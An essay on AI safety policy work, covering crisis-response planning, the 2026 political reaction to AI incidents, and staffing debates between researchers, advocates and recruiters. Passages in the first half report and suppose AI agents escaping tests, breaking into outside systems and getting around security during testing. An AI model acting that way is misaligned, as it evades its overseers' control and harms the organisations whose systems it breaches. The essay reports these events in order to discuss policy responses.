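Speed matters partly because the first explanation of an event tends to stick. If reporters spend three days blaming a break-in on one company's carelessness, lawmakers will probably look for a way to penalize that company. A general rule is more likely if reporters hear early that any developer could lose control in the same way.

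Suppose a four-person group in Washington wants companies to get an outside safety audit before they let AI agents work unsupervised. The group prepares for an announcement that an agent has escaped from a test and disrupted a hospital's computers.

| Time | Task | What the group prepares in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First three hours | Check the facts and decide whether the plan applies | Three security experts who have agreed to take calls, and a written test for what counts as a crisis |
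| By evening | Send a one-page explanation to 30 aides and ten reporters | A draft with blanks for the company, the system and the damage |
| Next day | Offer the audit rule to two committees | A two-page summary, a full legal text and a legislator who has read both |
| First week | Respond to proposals that would make things worse | Short replies to the three most likely ones |
| A month later | Record what went wrong and revise the plan | A date in the calendar |

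The written test matters because an aide who gets an urgent call about an incident that turns out to be trivial may not answer the next call.

The value of such a plan depends on the chance of a crisis and on how much preparation improves the odds that lawmakers use the proposal. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a suitable crisis in the next two years, and that in a crisis Congress has a 5 percent chance of adopting the audit rule if the group has a text and a sponsor ready, and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. Preparation then raises the chance of adoption by 30 percent of four percentage points, or 1.2 points. If the plan costs $50,000 in staff time, the expected cost per additional rule adopted is about $4.2 million, roughly half of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

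These inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. With a 10 percent chance of a crisis and odds that rise only from 1 to 2 percent, the gain is a tenth of a percentage point and the price is $50 million. The quality of the rule matters as much. If there is a 25 percent chance that the audit rule would do as much harm as a good rule would do good, the expected benefit falls by half.

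At least three bipartisan proposals existed when Coxon resigned, and none had become law by December 2026. This is weak evidence that a bill that is ready when a crisis comes has less than an even chance of passing. Three proposals in a single crisis are too few to show whether the chance is nearer 1 percent or 10, and Congress may still pass one of them in 2027.

A few people who had made crisis plans early in the year said the plans helped them respond to OpenAI's disclosure in July. Nobody has compared their results with those of people who had no plan.

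The timing of events in 2026 suggests that a plan should also name a second place to take a proposal, in case a crisis arrives when the legislature is about to adjourn. California's legislature had already passed several relevant bills by 9 September, so they needed only the governor's signature when attention peaked. OpenAI endorsed four of them on 9 September, including one that would require companies making synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Lehane acknowledged that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed the company's mind about some of the four.

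### Whether the events needed advocates

One reading of September is that events such as a resignation persuade politicians by themselves, which would make years of briefings look like a poor use of time. No advocacy group had ever reached 110 million people with one message. Rozen reported on 10 September that lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI had joined the reaction, which was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff.

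The break-ins were the actual accidents, and companies disclosed them in July. Coxon's post reported no new accident, yet it seems to have alarmed Congress more. He added a plain explanation of what people inside the companies thought such accidents could lead to. That is public education, although no campaign group could have supplied a messenger who had just given up his shares in Anthropic. The people who responded with a bill ready, such as Lieu and Hawley, had already taken an interest in the subject.

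Attention alone didn't produce agreement either. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little consensus among lawmakers about what to do. Solender described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI because it would save staff from learning the subject. This fits Green-Lowe's estimate that most aides have less than half an hour a year to spend on AI.

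Some critics think Congress was too easily persuaded. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the government could use existing laws, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. That motive is plausible for a chief executive, but it doesn't explain why an employee would give up shares weeks before they could be sold to the public.

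### A crisis can bring the wrong response

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who had also argued against an AI safety mass movement, argues that the first AI shock may concern a side issue such as deepfakes. Politicians would then build their defences against that issue, and once they had taken positions and passed laws, a later and more relevant shock would change less. Leicht compares the hope for a warning shot with France's response to German rearmament. The French recognised the danger in the 1930s and spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the German border, but in 1940 the German army went around it through the Ardennes.

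The events of September partly support this. The accidents that started the alarm involved AI systems escaping control, but Cruz described the Senate bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats might have left out the problem that prompted it, while stopping states from filling part of the gap. The House spent some of its few remaining days on data centres. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, told the UN eight days later that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Richard Ngo's fear that alarm turns into a race seems well founded in Trump's case, although Trump had described AI as a race before.

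The Maginot Line was itself well planned, but for a broad infantry attack like those of the First World War. A group that prepares a single draft law for a single imagined crisis could make the same mistake. Leicht recommends investing in ways to quickly identify AI's part in an accident, and building alliances with groups that work on other harms from AI, so that safety advocates have a place in the discussion whichever problem comes first. The September coalition, which included consumer and family organisations, looks much like the alliances he recommended.

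Chatham House, a British think tank, studied three earlier crises to see when a crisis leads to lasting changes in how governments work. It found that such changes are most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all major powers, technical experts have accepted authority, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. The 2008 financial crisis met all four conditions and brought stricter banking rules in many countries. Covid killed more than seven million people by official counts, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted the experts, and created few lasting international arrangements.

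The closest precedent for the events of 2026 is WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but international rules hardly changed, because no institution had the authority to make them. The AI break-ins of 2026 did less damage, and the president of the country where they happened denied there was a problem. By Chatham House's conditions, no one could reasonably have expected more than modest domestic reform, and a treaty was unachievable whatever advocates had drafted.

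### Ambiguous incidents and the case for waiting

Segerie has argued that ambiguous incidents persuade nobody. His example is Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Someone already worried about AI could see this as a dangerous capability appearing when expected, while a sceptic could dismiss it as advertising.

Other evidence suggests that Mythos did have an effect. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says the model got the attention of a Congress that had largely ignored AI since a series of closed briefings for senators. The executive order of June 2026, which gave the Treasury its new role in AI security, also followed the announcement. Both responses treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem, because that was the part of the danger officials already understood. Segerie's claim is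 stronger if it is about loss of control, because a model's ability to hack does not show that it would act against its developer's wishes.

The July break-ins were harder to explain away, but only because the companies admitted that their systems had done something nobody had asked for. Leicht points out that a cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of a skilled criminal, and that investigators may establish the truth only after politicians have lost interest. Lehane wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models get around during testing. Such a rule would make the cause of the next accident clearer, even if it didn't prevent the accident.

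Some people would rather wait for a clear warning shot, and their concern about credibility is reasonable. Lawmakers remember who raised the alarm too early, and it is easier to ask them for sacrifices after people have seen some damage. But the wait could be very long. Leicht notes that near-misses rarely make national headlines, and good safeguards would stop small accidents while letting through only the most determined attackers, so the first obvious harm might be very large. People also get used to gradually worsening news. An agent breaking into one outside system was a scandal in July 2026, but the tenth such case may get little coverage.

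Waiting for a clear warning also fails if catastrophe comes without one. Someone who waits, and gives even odds that a clear and survivable accident will come first, accepts a 50 percent chance of never acting. Preparing drafts and contacts now doesn't depend on a clear warning, because Lieu, Hawley and the California legislators could all use theirs after incidents that many people still considered ambiguous.

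## Which people are scarce

A small number of people wrote the drafts and made the contacts that lawmakers relied on in September 2026. Anyone who wants to join them has to choose a kind of work, but people in the field disagree about its talent bottleneck, the kind of worker whose shortage limits what the field achieves. Since 2023, some have named policy drafters, and others have named advocates, recruiters or experienced managers. Most of the evidence comes from people who employ, train or fund the workers they say are missing.

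### What employers wanted in 2023

Sam Clarke interviewed a few people who were hiring for AI governance jobs at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could work out what a government or company should do and turn the answer into a concrete proposal. Demand was high because chances to change policy had become more common. Few people could do the work, because it requires both strategic judgement and practical knowledge. Someone proposing a licence for AI developers, for example, has to judge whether licensing would do more good than harm, and know which office would issue the licences and what staff it would need.

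The employers also told Clarke that many junior candidates wrote poorly or knew too few facts about how governments make policy. They said some had spent too much effort learning what each AI safety organisation was doing.

Interviews with employers show whom they want to hire, which may not be whom the field most needs. For example, a research organisation will notice a shortage of researchers long before it notices a shortage of lobbyists. One of the employers interviewed was GovAI, which researches AI governance, and GovAI's Ben Garfinkel advised Clarke on the project. Even so, these interviews are the fullest public account of hiring in AI governance, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on the subject from the previous three years. The review found almost nothing newer on what governance employers want.

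### Green-Lowe's count

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The fractions come from people who divided their time. He looked at organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to the work they supported.

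He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and people at organisations that mainly recruit, raise money or run conferences. He also left out anyone who seemed to want AI companies to make all the decisions. The table shows how some of his other choices affect the ratio.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
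|---|---|---|---|
| As he published it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With the Center for AI Policy's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With credit for advocacy that researchers do part-time | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |

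He left out his own staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. For the last row, he assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it per hour as professionals.

The lowest ratio of researchers to advocates in any version is almost three to one. The categories are a bigger problem than the totals. A policy analyst who drafts bills counts as a researcher, so most of the people Clarke's employers couldn't find would be researchers, the group Green-Lowe considers overstaffed. The field could have too many researchers overall and still have too few who can write a usable proposal. Outsiders can't check Green-Lowe's classifications because he kept the list private to protect organisations that avoid publicity, though he offered to share it with people who had a specific concern.

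Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The 2025 estimate of roughly 500 non-technical workers worldwide groups people by the type of organisation they work for. It puts 161 in research organisations, 79 in advocacy organisations and 223 in a governance category that includes both GovAI and the EU AI Office. Leaving out the governance category gives about two researchers per advocate, and treating everyone in it as a researcher gives almost five. Readers from two of the listed institutes said the figures for their own institutes were wrong, one too high and the other too low. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable headcount for 2026.

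Green-Lowe's count may be out of date. Public First Action, the network that supported Alex Bores, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But much of that money could go to election advertising without creating many jobs for advocates.

Industry lobbying on AI has grown too. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that 6,110 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 1,672 at the end of 2022. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations. That is about 110 lobbyists in total for each advocate Green-Lowe counted. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects and some of the increase came from disputes over data centres and energy.

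### Does the field need more advocates than researchers?

Green-Lowe argues that the size of a team limits how useful its support workers can be. A crew of 1,000 builders can keep a full-time surveyor busy, but if only two people are building houses, one of them shouldn't spend all year surveying. He thinks advocates are the builders in AI governance because they ask lawmakers to change AI companies' incentives, while researchers are support workers who help advocates do this better.

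Green-Lowe also ranks work by how many steps it is from a change in law. Passing a law is zero steps away, persuading a legislator is one, drafting the text is two, commenting on a proposal is three and general theory is four. A theoretical paper helps only if a commentator uses it, a drafter accepts the comment, an advocate presents the draft and a legislator acts. If each step had an even chance, one paper in 16 would affect a law. He would put perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the field on drafting and most of the rest on advocacy.

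A simple, illustrative model can test the argument. Suppose that results equal C^b × S^a, where C is the number of advocates, S is the number of researchers, and the exponents b and a represent how much advocacy and research count, respectively. In this model, neither group achieves anything without the other. One more advocate raises results by a fraction of about b/C, and one fewer researcher lowers them by about a/S. Moving people from research to advocacy therefore helps until b/C equals a/S, which happens when the number of researchers per advocate, S/C, equals a/b. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 is right only if research counts 3.6 times as much as advocacy.

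The next table applies the model to the 258 people in Green-Lowe's count. It assumes a and b add up to one, so doubling both groups would double the results.

| How much each kind of work counts | Best number of researchers | Best number of advocates | Improvement over the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research 3.6 times as much | 202 | 56 | None |
| Research twice as much | 172 | 86 | 4% |
| Both the same | 129 | 129 | 22% |
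| Advocacy three times as much | 65 | 194 | 91% |

If research matters twice as much as advocacy, the present imbalance does almost no harm. Green-Lowe's argument for a large shift holds only if advocacy matters at least as much as research, and nobody has measured whether it does.

His best evidence comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, including some whose members sat on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Later he met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works, and an aide who needed an explanation of what a data centre is. Answering such questions requires no new research. These meetings show that lawmakers lack basic information, but they don't show that lawmakers would vote differently if they had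 it.

The model leaves out several advantages of research. A good definition of a serious AI incident can be useful for years, while an advocate has to start again with someone new when an aide changes jobs. Research is also easier to use in other countries. An adviser in Ottawa can use a paper written in London, but a lobbyist in Washington can't do much for a Canadian bill. Counting researchers and advocates within one country therefore makes the imbalance look worse than it is.

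The model's most serious omission is that research can reveal that a request is mistaken. In the model, more advocates always improve results, but if they are asking for a rule that would start an arms race, more of them will do more damage. Green-Lowe answers that almost any policy would be better than the present situation, in which he expects companies to keep going until a model kills everyone. For someone who shares that expectation, delay is a greater danger than a mistaken request, but someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent has much more reason to fund researchers who look for flaws.

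It is also unclear how quickly advocates learn from experience. Green-Lowe says full-time advocates improve because they can watch politicians' faces and adjust their pitch. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* replied that even experienced advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked, and often disagree about it.

### Segerie's agreement and the summit survey

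In 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that the field should have about as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. He used Green-Lowe's ratio, so his agreement doesn't independently confirm the count. He told readers to discount his view because he leads an organisation that does advocacy. He added experience from outside the United States. He guessed that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. When colleagues told him that an institution was "already covered", he sometimes found this meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

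Segerie expects the shortage of advocates to get worse as AI takes over more research, because AI won't by default speed up the work of getting people to agree. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the staffing model. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, results rise by the same proportion however people are split between research and advocacy, so the best ratio stays at a/b. His conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that lawmakers can't absorb any more research.

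A survey from February 2026 is consistent with Segerie's view. The respondents were 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. Each could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy most often, while technical safety research came tenth of 14, with 15 percent choosing it. The question was about extra resources, so the low rank doesn't mean that respondents thought technical research was unimportant.

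The survey reflects the opinions of one circle of people. A critic estimated that the invited group represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject, and objected that the organisers had asked attendees to read essays by some of the group's most prominent members. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the essays. In essays written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money.

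### The case for recruiters and trainers

In March 2026, Asya Bergal pointed to a different shortage, of people who bring others into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), she argues that many people about to join research and policy organisations would achieve more by running courses, events and student groups for this purpose. Her reasoning is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, and then does the same, nearly doubles their own contribution.

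Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, and 60 percent included a programme or organisation that her team funded. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 11 percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She points out that some respondents were recruited through the programmes themselves, that people may have credited a funder's projects because the funder was asking, and that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. The survey covers only people who entered the field or were close to it, so even a better sample of them wouldn't show how many others took the same courses and went elsewhere, or how many of those who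 entered would have done so anyway.

Recruiting can also do harm. Bergal mentions programmes that misrepresent the subject, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give influence to someone who damages the field. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who was a large donor to effective altruist causes before his conviction for fraud. She still thinks the benefits have been much larger than the harms.

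One reader argued that by 2028 AI systems might do research better than half of the people now starting out, which would make recruiting those people pointless. The reader agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications work. Bergal replied that many newcomers, even some students, do useful work within a year.

The weakness in Bergal's arithmetic is that a recruit adds nothing without a job or some other way to contribute, and there are already far more applicants than places.

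### Many applicants and unfilled jobs

MATS is a fellowship that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme (MATS, 2026), and it takes about 120 fellows at a time (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), or roughly one applicant in 18. Pivotal's research fellowship accepts 3.5 percent of applicants, and Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* says that rates between 1 and 5 percent are common. LawAI, a legal research institute, received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications in 2025 as in 2024, while its core staff grew from 20 to 28, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

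These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to more than one programme. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places. Every programme accepts 3 percent of its applicants, but together they have room for 30 percent of the people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, and that a number in the mid-hundreds will complete governance fellowships.

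Employers nevertheless struggle to fill jobs, mainly because they lack experienced people who can supervise beginners. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly about technical work. They described organisations that had money to hire but nobody with time to train a junior employee, and that therefore hired only people who could work alone from the start. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. To accept one applicant in ten at the same ratio, it would need about 183 mentors.

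When nobody has time to correct a bad hire, employers favor people they have worked with or whom trusted colleagues recommend, which puts experienced outsiders at a disadvantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had worked in fields such as law, operations and communications for an average of 15 years. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. So the field can lack senior staff even while capable senior people are trying to enter it.

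Jobs can also be scarce. If the 500-person non-technical field grew by 40 percent in a year, as LawAI did, it would add 200 jobs, fewer than the number of people finishing governance fellowships. Some of those people will find work in government or at AI companies, but many of the rest will compete for the few openings. The closure of the Center for AI Policy showed that even experienced advocates can be out of work.

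That closure is compatible with the summit attendees' view that the field has enough money, because the money is not equally available for all kinds of work. Probably well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which can't or won't support some types of project. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and that they leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. More donations won't help much until more people can assess applications.

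Job advertisements show the effects of all this, but not how much each cause contributes. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research skills were among the main requirements in 43 percent of them, policy skills in 24 percent and outreach skills in 7 percent. At nonprofits, the outreach figure was 21 percent. Green-Lowe could cite the low overall figure for outreach as proof of neglect, and an opponent could cite it as proof that employers don't need advocates. The figures also partly reflect funders' preferences, because employers can advertise only the jobs that somebody will pay for.

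The advertisements are evidence against the habit of promoting researchers to run organisations. Employers asked for management skills in about half of the 349 leadership jobs and policy skills in a third, but research skills in only 9 percent.

### What this means for someone choosing

Under the staffing model, one more advocate in the United States is worth about 3.6 more researchers if research and advocacy count equally. But that figure compares people of average ability in each job. Someone who would be five times as good at research as at advocacy should still do research, even if the model is correct. One of Bergal's readers had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. A person with ten years in public health may do more good by staying there.

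#### Skills and experience

For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they found hardest to hire. The leaders named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. One to three years of policy experience is enough for many jobs. Several employers said that, outside technical research, someone with a useful skill could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship. Barnes works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to apply for these jobs, so he may slightly understate how much experience and knowledge they require.

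For governance jobs, the people MATS interviewed most wanted candidates with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Todd likewise calls people in government who understand the technology "an especially pressing bottleneck". A software engineer who spends two years in a legislator's office would help with this shortage, as would a civil servant who spends six months learning how companies test AI models. However, MATS spoke to few governance employers, so its finding about governance jobs is less certain than its findings about technical work.

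#### Nationality and location

Citizenship rules and the need to live near a particular capital make some people more valuable than their qualifications suggest. For example, a Belgian lawyer who understands AI can apply to the EU AI Office, but a better-known American expert can't. People outside the United States, Britain and the EU have fewer options, and a reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few fellowships open to them are mostly technical. They may do better by working with their own government, where perhaps nobody else has raised the subject, though there is often no local organisation to pay them.

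#### Temperament

Green-Lowe thinks the best advocates tend to be extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense how they feel, whereas research means many hours of reading and writing alone. Advocates also have to be polite to people who are wrong, settle for part of what they wanted, and work for years without knowing whether they made a difference. People who need to see results may prefer teaching or running events, which Trevor Levin, a colleague of Bergal's, says often involve more social contact and quicker feedback.

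The next table suggests ways to try each kind of work before changing jobs.

| Work | Whom it tends to suit | A test that takes about ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preparation | People who like legal detail and write clearly | Turn one idea into a two-page rule and ask a lawyer to find a way around it |
| Network building | People who like meetings and remember what others need | Ask five legislators' offices for a short meeting and find out what they are working on |
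| Public education | People who can explain things without jargon | Give a talk at a library and ask listeners a week later what they remember |
| Recruiting and training | People who organise well and follow up | Run a reading group for a month and see who wants to continue |

One failure at policy preparation, network building or public education is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to it. Public education is especially hard to judge early, because a few videos and books reach huge audiences and most reach almost nobody. Bergal thinks courses and events are a safer choice for most people, since they can influence careers without being exceptionally good.

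Applying for a fellowship can be worthwhile despite the odds. Pivotal notes that a strong candidate's chances may be well above the average rate. Someone with a 3.5 percent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 30 percent chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent, but they aren't fully independent because a weak application will usually be weak everywhere. A rejection may still be weak evidence of a lack of ability, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends that programmes use rejection letters to direct people to other opportunities.

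#### A few hours a month

People who keep their current jobs can still help. Todd suggests donating, talking to people they know, or helping others get jobs in the field. MATS started as a side project of full-time students at Stanford.

Answering a public consultation is one of the easiest ways to begin. Governments often ask for written comments on proposed rules, and anyone can respond. Barnes counts contributing to consultations as policy experience. A response that explains loss of control may also stand out, because few submissions to the UN's 2026 consultation mentioned it.

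The best responses use knowledge that officials lack. Suppose a government asks how AI companies should report serious incidents. A hospital pharmacist who has spent years reporting medication errors knows that staff hide near misses when they expect blame. She could answer only the question her experience bears on, describe what went wrong at her hospital, and suggest wording to protect employees who report in good faith. Two pages would be enough, and she could write them in an evening or two.

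Green-Lowe warns that the junior official who catalogues such a response is the only person it is certain to reach. He advises people who write about policy to spend another 5 percent of their time getting the work to someone with authority, or eight hours for a paper that took four weeks. For the pharmacist, that would be less than half an hour, enough to send her two pages to her representative and ask for a meeting.
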